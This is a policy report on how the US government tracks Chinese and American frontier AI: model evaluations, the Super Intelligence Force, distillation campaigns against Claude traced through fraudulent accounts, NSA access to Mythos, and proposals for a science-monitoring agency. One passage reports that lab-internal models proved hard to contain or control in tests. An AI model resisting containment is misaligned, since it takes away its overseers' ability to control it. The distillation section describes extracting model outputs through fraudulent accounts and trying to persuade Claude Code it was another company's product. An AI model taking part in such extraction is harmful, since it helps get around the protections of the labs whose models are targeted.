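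Scores are also poor evidence of how a lab got its results. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation that Moonshot distilled an American model. But K3 could be just as weak if Moonshot had put little effort into its hacking ability. Server logs or staff testimony would be much better evidence.

The biggest gap in what these bodies can see is unreleased work. Anthropic had given CAISI access to Mythos Preview, which was closed to the public, so CAISI could include it in its report on GLM-5.2. CAISI had no unreleased Chinese model to compare with it. If Moonshot had kept a model stronger than K3 for its own engineers, the joint assessment could not have detected it. Repeated tests let officials estimate when Chinese labs will probably reach today's American level, but an unexpected leap by one lab would break the trend.

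If CAISI still hasn't published any evaluations since the summer, the public also has no official score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December, though the agencies may get one privately.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, a few days after AI executives signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. He called the accord "morally binding". Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, chairs the force. He was a Wall Street lawyer before he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and he then led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

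The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, a lawyer who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, formerly of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Several of them know the technology business well, but none of the four leaders has worked as an AI researcher.

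The group's report is due around the beginning of February 2027, if its 120-day period began with the announcement. It will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The group will also consider whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about hacks, security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. But officials expect industry to remain mainly responsible for managing risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The White House can extend the group's term or hand its work to an agency.

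The best argument for choosing Clayton is that he can combine information about Chinese and American labs. His agencies collect intelligence on the Chinese labs, and he now has a reason to ask the American ones how their best models compare. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had already been seeking a bigger role in evaluating advanced models. Clayton has also run a regulator that depends on companies disclosing information they might prefer to hide. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Clayton's reviews in Washington were mostly favourable after his first two weeks.

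The appointment also creates a conflict between Clayton's two jobs, because he is expected to make the president's AI policy succeed and also to tell the president if it is failing. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Having said so publicly, he may find it harder to accept an assessment that China is further behind than the White House fears, or that racing is making the risks worse. Labs may also be less frank with the head of foreign intelligence than with the Commerce Department, especially about employees who are foreign citizens.

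Democrats in Congress have a more basic objection. Representative Lori Trahan said the force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. A better-funded CAISI could have supplied the comparison with American models without giving Clayton a second job. But if the force recommends a legal duty to report incidents and Congress enacts it, officials would learn things about unreleased American models that labs can now keep to themselves.

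## How much do governments learn from the labs themselves?

An AI lab knows what its unreleased models can do, which employees have access to them, and what customers ask of the models it sells. Some customers of American labs work for Chinese rivals, so the American labs' server records can contain evidence about those rivals that satellite images and published papers do not. American officials usually see this information only when a lab offers it.

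### Tracing a rival through its accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but resellers do. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

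The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in about a month. A single account could easily look ordinary, so Anthropic had to compare many of them. The signs of distillation included near-identical prompts, coordinated timing, shared payment methods and a narrow focus on one skill. Outsiders cannot see these patterns unless the lab or a cloud company shares its records.

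Anthropic linked groups of accounts to particular labs by comparing IP addresses, the servers that carried the traffic, and metadata, the technical details attached to each request. In some cases other companies had seen the same users on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and found that metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax it relied on metadata and servers, then checked the timing against the lab's public product plans. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions.

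Anthropic did not publish the researchers' names. An agency that had the names would know who was collecting training data for DeepSeek, which it could not learn from a paper with 197 authors. It still would not know how important those people were, because a lab can give data collection to a junior engineer.

The MiniMax case was more useful as a warning because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could also see that MiniMax wanted to improve the model's coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Government testers learn much less before a Chinese model is released, since they have nothing to test.

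Traffic volume is a poor guide to which lab leads. MiniMax made almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had the best Chinese model two months later. Z.ai, which took the lead in June, was not among the three labs that Anthropic named.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June 10 letter to senators. According to Reuters, the company said operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account.

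The resellers make such counts harder to interpret. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that also serves professors, students and hobbyists, sometimes at discounts of 70% to 90%. Some resellers sell records of their customers' requests and Claude's answers to model makers. A Chinese lab can therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, and some of the traffic from a suspicious group of accounts may come from ordinary users. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with ordinary users' requests. Anthropic's attributions may well be right even if its totals are somewhat off.

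### What the government added

The government's public accusations followed Anthropic's. In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House sent agency heads a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that the State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable. Anthropic had named the same three labs in February.

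The NSA, the FBI and CISA gave a much fuller account in a joint advisory on September 8. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describe the advisory's claims about each company. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies linked Moonshot to 18 American models.

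| Chinese company | Anthropic's accusation | The agencies' accusation in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February: over 150,000 exchanges, mainly for reasoning and for grading answers | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Moonshot | February: over 3.4 million, for coding, computer vision and agents | Used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
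| MiniMax | February: over 13 million, for coding and tool use | Used Claude and Gemini; tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product |
| Alibaba | June: 28.8 million in about six weeks | Used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| StepFun | Not in the February report | Took reasoning and coding skills from Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not in the February report | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

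The agencies mainly added breadth by describing activity on the models of four companies, whereas each American lab can see only its own platform, as OpenAI's Sasha Baker had pointed out. Someone had therefore combined at least some of the records. Shepard (2026) notes in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the agencies also went further than earlier accusers by setting out which models each accused company had used and why.

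Some of the advisory's details had already appeared in Anthropic's February report, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's trick of asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. Three agencies signed the advisory, but they may simply have accepted Anthropic's account of these points.

The agencies are more likely to have learned other details through their own work. They described StepFun's pools of employee accounts, and central systems that choose the cheapest route to an American model and strip out identifying metadata. Much of this happens inside the Chinese companies, so an American lab sees only the resulting traffic. Intercepted messages or a human source could reveal it, though a reseller might also know some of it.

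A few of the claims don't fit the models' release dates. The agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. But all the Claude and Gemini models that SecureWorld lists for DeepSeek came out after R1, as did GPT-5 and Grok 4. Only some versions of GPT-4 came out early enough. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. In that case, the advisory gives less support to their complaint that the original V3's $5.6 million price left out the cost of distilled data.

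The timing of the claim about Kimi K3 is tight but possible. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and withdrew it three days later, when the Commerce Department restricted its export. Anthropic announced on June 30 that it would restore access, and Moonshot released K3 in July. At the daily rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, Moonshot could have collected nearly two million exchanges in the first three days.

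The agencies described distillation by Alibaba in late 2025, while Anthropic's letter was about a campaign from April to June 2026 that Anthropic called the largest it had seen. The agencies may have had separate evidence of an earlier campaign, but their claim, as The Next Web reports it, does not confirm the later one.

The agencies also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Distilled text is a tiny part of these models' training data by volume. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a small amount of well-chosen reasoning can improve a model a lot late in training, so distillation probably matters far more than that percentage implies. Neither figure measures how good the models would have been without it.

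The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence of state direction.

The advisory was a better list of leading Chinese labs than anything the government had published before. It included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the three that had recently held the lead in China, while the Pentagon's June list of military companies included none of them. The agencies chose the six for their conduct, but this also tended to pick out leading labs, because labs near the frontier have the most use for a frontier model's answers.

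### Who gains from the accusations?

Anthropic competes with the companies it named. It has long supported export controls on chips, and it argued in the February report that distillation on this scale strengthens the case for controls because it requires advanced chips. In the June letter it asked the government to penalise Chinese labs that behave badly, and noted that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026), so Anthropic was asking for new protection.

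American labs also stand to gain from Anthropic's accusation. Chinese open-weight models have undercut American prices for two years (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*), and customers who think those prices depend on theft may pay more for an American model. But American labs are in an awkward position to accuse others, because many authors and artists are suing them for training on copyrighted work, and Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models (Engadget, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Lichtenberg (2026) described Anthropic's accusation as part of a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

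Anthropic also had a reason to keep quiet, since investors may pay less for a company whose product rivals can copy. A lab's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, and an official with permission to read the server logs could check whether they contain 13 million suspicious exchanges.

Outsiders have checked some of the labs' claims much better than others. American and British government testers examined Mythos Preview, so the evidence that it is skilled at hacking does not rest on Anthropic's word. According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google reported in February that their own models had faced distillation attempts similar to those Anthropic described. Their reports make it much less likely that Anthropic made up the attempts, but both companies share Anthropic's commercial interest.

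Anyone can run DeepSeek's V3 and ask what it is. It often answers that it is ChatGPT, as Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute told the House committee on China. That is consistent with distillation, meaning that DeepSeek trained V3 on ChatGPT's outputs, but does not prove it, because the web is full of ChatGPT's answers and a model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from those.

Nobody has publicly checked the counts of exchanges or the links to individual researchers. The agencies could have compared Anthropic's logs with their own intelligence, but if they did, they have not published the results.

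China's replies to the advisory provide little information. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called it a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, and Mao Ning of the foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web notes that the ministry did not answer any of the claims about particular companies.

### Early access and the Five Eyes warning

Agencies get more reliable information from a lab when they can use its model themselves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes two people who said the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations and publicly named only 12. British intelligence had access through UK AISI. Anthropic's employees also worked with the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes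 intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, which cites The Guardian.

Public accounts of the NSA's findings conflict. In June Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The Economist repeated the remark, but its defence editor later wrote that an American official had said Warner misunderstood, and that authorised NSA testers had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in internal networks. Either version would mean that the agency had learned something about the model by testing it.

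The government then cut off some of its own access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts learned they would lose the newer model after the June export restrictions. The official quoted by The Economist's editor said the NSA's testers had lost Mythos too, because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations. Another source thought the agency might keep earlier versions under older agreements. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but in late June an analyst might not have had the best American model to compare with a Chinese one.

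On June 22, a few days after those analysts heard the news, the heads of cyber-defence bodies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a joint warning. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed industry's expectations and transform both hacking and defence, and warns, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Most of it is advice on familiar tasks, such as installing security updates faster and replacing old systems. It names no lab or model and gives no evidence for the timeline.

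News reports made the warning sound more specific. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, Regan wrote for CNN that models whose attacks could overwhelm governments' and companies' defences were months away, though the officials had not described any such model.

The agencies may have been reporting what they had seen in Mythos, but this is an inference. Their access and the warning are both on record, and an agency that had watched the model find flaws in its own networks would have good reason to sound urgent. Officials gave a different explanation in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), saying that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models had helped prompt the warning. Axios added that the two countries had got closer to the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

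If that is right, the agencies had underestimated foreign labs again, 17 months after R1. The Japanese example is weaker than the Chinese one, because Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra passes tasks to publicly available models, many of them from American labs. It shows how hard it is to restrict access to a capability, but not that Japan had trained its own frontier model.

### Models that stay inside the lab

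Early access helps only with models a lab chooses to share. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

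OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The employees are well placed to know, but outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "far more powerful" how many months ahead the internal models are.

This makes it harder for an agency to judge the gap with China, especially since Chinese labs may also be holding back strong models. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Axios it is quite possible they "have things privately that are really, really good."

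Staff at the American labs are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The government could then lose sight of those models, because the 30-day period for review under Executive Order 14409 is counted back from a planned release to partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats that review and the June export order as signs of a broader shift towards handling access to frontier AI as a security matter. If the labs stop releasing their best models, they will make more of the decisions about access themselves.

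### The NSA's request about cryptography

Labs sometimes discover something in an agency's own speciality. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

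In their joint statement of December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, a claim outsiders cannot check while the findings stay secret.

The NSA employs many mathematicians and can check that claim better than almost anyone. Its request shows it took the work seriously, but not whether the findings were new to it. The agency protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it would want secrecy whether it had just learned of a weakness or had been using it for years. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

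The labs volunteered the information, and the NSA could only ask them to pause. A Chinese lab that made a similar discovery would probably report it to the Chinese government, and the NSA would have to learn of it by spying.

### What the government offers in return

Labs have more reason to share information if they get something back, and the most obvious thing the government can offer is protection from spies. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The hearing covered threats in general, but the witnesses described AI labs as a target and urged more protection for them, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

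President Trump had ordered some of that protection a month earlier, in section 4(c) of his June memorandum, including shared threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. An agency that knows which Chinese lab is recruiting inside an American one could warn the company, and the company could spot suspicious access to its files that the agency would never see. The prosecutions of lab employees began with that kind of internal evidence.

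Sharing information among several labs is harder. The agencies called for it in the September advisory, but SecureWorld notes that they did not settle who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have. Competing labs may hesitate to pool records that reveal their customers and the weaknesses in their defences.

The government could learn the most about people in the labs by helping to vet their staff. A lab that asks for this help has to identify the employees with access to its most valuable secrets, and that list would be a much better guide to the important people in American AI than any count of citations. It would include engineers who have never published, but also some administrators who only manage access to the secrets. But a lab that expects officials to use the names for other purposes, such as immigration checks on foreign staff, can send a short list or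 none at all.

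## Would a dedicated science-monitoring agency do better?

China has had a national system for following foreign science since the 1950s. The United States has no single body that does this, and several American groups want their government to build a similar but much smaller system.

### How China's system works

In August 1956 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a twelve-year plan for science. Article 57 made "S&T intelligence" workers responsible for reporting the latest results at home and abroad, so that Chinese scientists could absorb them quickly and avoid repeating work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an information institute that year. In 1958 the institute became the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), which now belongs to the science ministry.

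This history comes from *China's Use of Open Sources*, a chapter in a 2013 book by William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi. Hannas used to manage the CIA's open-source work on Chinese science and now works at CSET, the Georgetown research group. He has written much of the American research on the system and campaigns for an American equivalent.

The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence", and the system combines a library service with an intelligence service. Material reaches its users in roughly this way:

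1. A ministry, laboratory or company describes what it needs, and collectors explain what they can realistically find.
2. Collectors gather foreign journals, conference papers, patents, technical standards and product samples. Science diplomats in 52 countries also watch for breakthroughs and investment opportunities, according to Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021), in *China's Foreign Technology Wish List*.
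3. ISTIC and four other national centres store and index the material. The other four cover natural science, military technology, patents and standards.
4. Institutes in ministries, provinces and cities pass material to users and search for answers to particular problems.
5. Users report what helped, and collectors adjust what they look for.

By 1966 the system offered 11,000 foreign periodicals and more than five million foreign patents. Ordinary libraries also collect journals but seldom work so closely with engineers who are trying to build something.

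### Where the figure of 100,000 comes from

Supporters of an American agency often say that China has 100,000 people doing this work. Hannas and Chang's 2021 report for CSET gives about that number, including collectors, analysts and field operatives. About a year earlier, *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, CSET's proposal for an American centre by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, gave a figure of more than 60,000. The older counts in the table come from the 2013 chapter.

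| Year | People | Who is in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | More than 25,000 | Staff of 412 institutes |
| 1985 | 60,000 | Institute staff plus workers in about 3,000 units inside companies and laboratories |
| 1995 | About 20,000 | Staff of 433 institutes |
| 2005 | 15,782 | Staff of 353 institutes |
| About 2020 | More than 60,000 | Collectors and analysts |
| 2021 | About 100,000 | Collectors, analysts and field operatives |

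In 1985 the whole workforce was about 2.4 times the size of the institutes' staff. At the same ratio, it would have been only about 38,000 people in 2005. For the total to be 100,000, the workforce in companies and laboratories must have grown a great deal, or Hannas and Chang must have used a broader definition.

Hannas told Congress in 2023 that China had more than 100,000 professionals "by their admission", according to The Washington Times (2023). When he repeated the number to senators in *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2025), he cited only the 2021 report. CSET has also summarised his research as showing 100,000 "analysts", although the original count included people who collect documents and spot talent. The system is certainly very large, but none of these numbers measures how many people follow AI.

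### Does it find the right people?

According to the 2013 chapter, the system gave important help to China's nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. Those are real successes, but finding papers about a technology that other countries already have is easier than judging which of 50 new labs will matter.

People inside China's collection system have complained for decades that it duplicates work and fails to get material to those who need it. In 1989 China's science commission found that some regions had duplicate documents that few people used, while others had too few documents. In 1991 Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, who taught military information collection, wrote in *A Brief History of the Development of Collection Work* that about 4,000 organisations were doing overlapping work, each defending its own "library". The organisations collected a great deal for few users, while people working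 on the economy struggled to get what they needed.

Those complaints are old, and databases have since solved some of the problems. But Hannas and Chang (2019), in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, still called much of China's wider effort to acquire technology "disorganized and duplicative". They counted talent spotting and the collection of open sources among its better-organised parts. A more recent Chinese article, *Opinions on the Development of China's Scientific and Technological Information in the New Era*, calls for better data and methods and for specialists who work together more efficiently.

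The best evidence about people comes from recruitment. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (2023), Hannas told a House subcommittee that he had found more than 100 members of the Thousand Talents Plan, a state recruitment programme, supporting Chinese AI, most of them from the United States and Europe. Chinese recruiters can evidently find foreign AI specialists willing to help, but the number does not show how many were leaders in their field or how many had approached the programme themselves.

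Shenzhen has built a more direct tool for finding people, a platform called "Supermind" that Newsweek reported on in February 2024. It cost about $280 million, according to a person who knew the project. Its operators say it covers 300 million papers and can locate 130 million scholars. A user can ask for five top experts in a field and then approach them. The centre behind the platform lists eight priority fields, and the only one close to AI is "brain science and brain-like intelligence".

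Supermind probably has the same weaknesses as American talent maps, because it relies on papers and draws on Western databases, including Clarivate's. ISTIC is helping to build its own citation database, according to STM's *ISTIC to build World Science Citation Database*, but that database would be no better for finding engineers whose labs have stopped publishing.

A Shenzhen company, Dongbi Data, and a UN office in China have published a list of the world's top 100 AI scientists, drawn from 100,000 influential papers. Peng reports in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists dominating the field's global top 100* that half of the scientists work in China. The list is probably a better guide to academic AI than to the leading labs.

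China's quick response to GPT-3 is weak evidence that its monitoring system works. OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, and a Beijing research institute announced a larger model, Wu Dao 2.0, the next year. Some Chinese researchers had clearly understood what OpenAI was doing, but they could have read OpenAI's paper themselves. A list of important foreign labs that ISTIC had drawn up in, say, 2018 would be a much better test. Without one, the evidence shows that China collects widely, but not that it identifies AI leaders better than anyone else.

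### How Beijing treats its own leading researchers

Chinese officials have an easier task at home, because they can ask companies who their most important people are, and a company would find it hard to refuse. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, though this was guidance and not a formal ban. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned.

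That same month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the lab, was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither showed how many researchers the travel limits affected.

If the reports are right, somebody has drawn up at least an informal list of people too valuable to lose, which would be useful to an American agency. Analysts could try to guess who is on it by looking for researchers who suddenly stop attending foreign conferences, but people also stay at home because of visas, work or children. Travel limits also give American scientists fewer chances to meet their Chinese counterparts and learn who did which work.

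The United States could not easily copy this approach. American officials have no general power to keep a company's staff in the country because they are good at AI.

### The American proposals

CSET has proposed a National Science and Technology Analysis Center. The proposal came from Hannas, Puglisi, Dewey Murdick (who had run the FUSE programme) and Tarun Chhabra (who now works for Anthropic). The centre would be independent, like the National Science Foundation, and would work mainly or entirely from open sources. It would advise on research spending and recruitment, forecast new technologies and look for unwanted transfers of American technology.

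Hannas told the House subcommittee that the agencies rank science below terrorism, economics, political leadership and military intentions. A separate centre would have no other subject competing for its budget. It could also run searches like the one in a pilot project by CSET and the company Amplyfi, which used machine learning to search Chinese-language web pages and found AI companies that two good commercial datasets had not labelled as such.

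In 2022 the Special Competitive Studies Project argued for a techno-economic intelligence centre inside the intelligence community. By January 2025 the think tank wanted to give much of the job to existing offices. Its *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age* recommended that the National Intelligence Council and ODNI's office for economic security regularly compare American and foreign technology. They would brief Congress and the public alongside the annual threat assessment. The think tank also wanted to move the CIA's open-source unit to ODNI and add at least 100 staff.

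Members of Congress preferred an office close to the president. Senators Michael Bennet, Ben Sasse and Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2022 to create an Office of Global Competition Analysis, and Bennet, Warner and Todd Young tried again in 2023. The office would have brought together experts from several departments and used intelligence and commercial data to compare the United States with its rivals in AI and other technologies.

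The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of CAISI, which currently depends on voluntary access. The new centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Its director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The centre would need only a few hundred advanced chips for its most sensitive tests, but they would have to be secured against foreign spies.

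| Proposal | Where it would sit | Main problem it would address | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Analysis Center | Outside the intelligence community | Low priority of science and open sources | No public sign that it exists |
| Techno-economic intelligence centre | Inside the intelligence community | Too little collection and analysis on foreign technology | No public sign of a centre, but Trump's June order made foreign AI a priority |
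| Office of Global Competition Analysis | Near the president | No regular comparison of American and foreign technology | Congress passed neither bill |
| Enlarged CAISI | Commerce Department | Too few testers, too little secure computing and no direct line to the president | CAISI's budget remains far below the proposed level |

The enlarged CAISI would be best at measuring gaps between models it could obtain, but it would do little to identify researchers. CSET's centre would be more useful for identifying labs and people.

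Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Innovation*, found that major intelligence reforms have usually followed an intelligence failure, a foreign crisis, pressure from Congress or a change of leaders. The release of DeepSeek's R1 looked like an intelligence failure and coincided with the arrival of a new president, but no new agency followed. The next opportunity to create one may come with the Super Intelligence Force's report.

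### Inside or outside the intelligence community?

The best reason to build the centre inside the intelligence community is access to secrets. An intercepted message could quickly settle a question that papers and company records leave open, such as whether a lab has a strong unreleased model. Analysts there also have an established route to the president, whereas officials may ignore a report from a small independent agency.

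Supporters of an outside centre reply that most of the evidence is public. Hannas told the House subcommittee that he had seen intelligence reports based almost entirely on open sources, to which the agencies had added "a classified snippet here and there" to justify their budgets. He used to work on such reports, so he is well placed to describe them, but he also wants science monitoring taken away from the agencies.

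The biggest advantage of working outside is probably being able to publish. Other researchers could correct a public map of AI labs, including the kind of mistaken career histories that appeared in the study of DeepSeek's staff. Cheng (2020) pointed out in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* that the government's Open Source Center, which took over from a Cold War service that translated foreign broadcasts, largely disappeared from public debate, partly because people could read its material only on government-approved computers. By contrast, Shenzhen offers Supermind free to all its residents, according to CSET's *International Science and Technology Information Center*.

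An outside centre could also hire people without waiting for top-level clearances, and its staff could attend conferences under their real affiliation. But most federal civil service jobs are open only to citizens, so a new federal agency would still have to turn away many of the foreign researchers who know Chinese labs best. A university or nonprofit working under contract could hire more of them, and CSET's proposal allows for such partners.

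The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hannas prefers an outside centre but, if that proved impossible, would accept a separate unit that reported directly to the Director of National Intelligence. Usher and colleagues want a dedicated open-source body in the long run but would start with a public-private partnership.

An outside centre looks better for naming and ranking labs, because it could publish its work and employ or consult more of the people who understand the field. A small team with security clearances could compare the centre's findings with secret reports and pass on warnings. But the centre would need a senior official who was obliged to read its work, since DeepSeek surprised officials even though ChinaTalk had publicly warned about it.

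### Three objections

The first objection is that a new centre could spend years repeating existing work. CAISI already tests models, Epoch AI ranks them, and CSET maps companies and papers. China's experience also shows that a national plan does not stop institutes from keeping their collections to themselves. However, American agencies already duplicate one another by buying the same commercial data separately, and the Special Competitive Studies Project proposes making them buy it through one office. A new centre should begin by buying or checking existing trackers' work, and hire its own analysts to fill the gaps, especially in Chinese-language sources and the careers of people who seldom publish.

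Political pressure is harder to prevent. A president who wants more money for AI may welcome a finding that China is close behind, while one who is negotiating with Beijing may want it kept quiet. Formal independence offers limited protection. The National Science Foundation, which CSET uses as its model, cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025 to suit the administration's priorities. Analysts inside the intelligence community are no safer. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council soon after the council had contradicted the White House's claims about a Venezuelan gang. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the council to be one of the bodies that compare technologies.

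Congress could help protect the centre from political interference by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its methods and results on set dates. An administration could still interfere, but outsiders would notice if a report failed to appear or a ranking changed without new data.

The most serious objection concerns surveillance of scientists in the United States. To compare Chinese and American labs, the centre would have to study both. Moving it outside the intelligence community would free it from some restrictions, but the Privacy Act of 1974 would still limit the records it could keep on citizens and permanent residents. The law generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people use their right to free speech, and a file on what a scientist publishes could plausibly count as such a record.

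CSET's design makes this worse, because the centre would look for unwanted technology transfers as well as study who leads in science. Researchers who remember the China Initiative would be reluctant to discuss their colleagues with an office that might treat the conversation as an investigative lead. Congress could give the work on transfers to the FBI and Commerce, and forbid the centre to share names with investigators except in an emergency. The centre could also study American labs as organisations and profile individual researchers only if they are abroad and not US persons. It would then know less about who matters in American AI, but the labs already have that information, and officials rarely need it except to protect or recruit someone.

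## Could an agency find a project that is hiding?

Most labs want attention because they have models to sell, but a government could fund an advanced model in secret. No large secret AI project has become public, so the best evidence on whether an agency could find one comes from earlier searches for secret scientific projects, especially atomic bomb programmes.

### Four searches

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and worked out that the United States had a secret nuclear project. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by anything, so he knew who ought to be publishing. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme, according to the physicist Rudolf Peierls in The New York Review of Books. The silence was deliberate,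 and Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how one group of physicists had begun trying to restrict knowledge of chain reactions in spring 1939.

Flerov could not tell from this the project's location, size or progress. Peierls doubted that the letter would have made a difference on its own, and by then spies had supplied much better evidence. A British government committee had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its report reached Moscow that October. The historian David Holloway said in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study only on September 28, 1942, after hearing about German work as well.

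The United States looked for a German bomb project much more systematically. Its search team belonged to the Manhattan Project, so it knew what such a project needed. In 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the team a watch list of leading German physicists and chemists. He also suggested looking for purchases of uranium, graphite, beryllium and heavy water, for plants that used conspicuous amounts of power, and for radioactivity in rivers downstream of suspicious sites (Houghton, *The Principal Uncertainty*, 2013).

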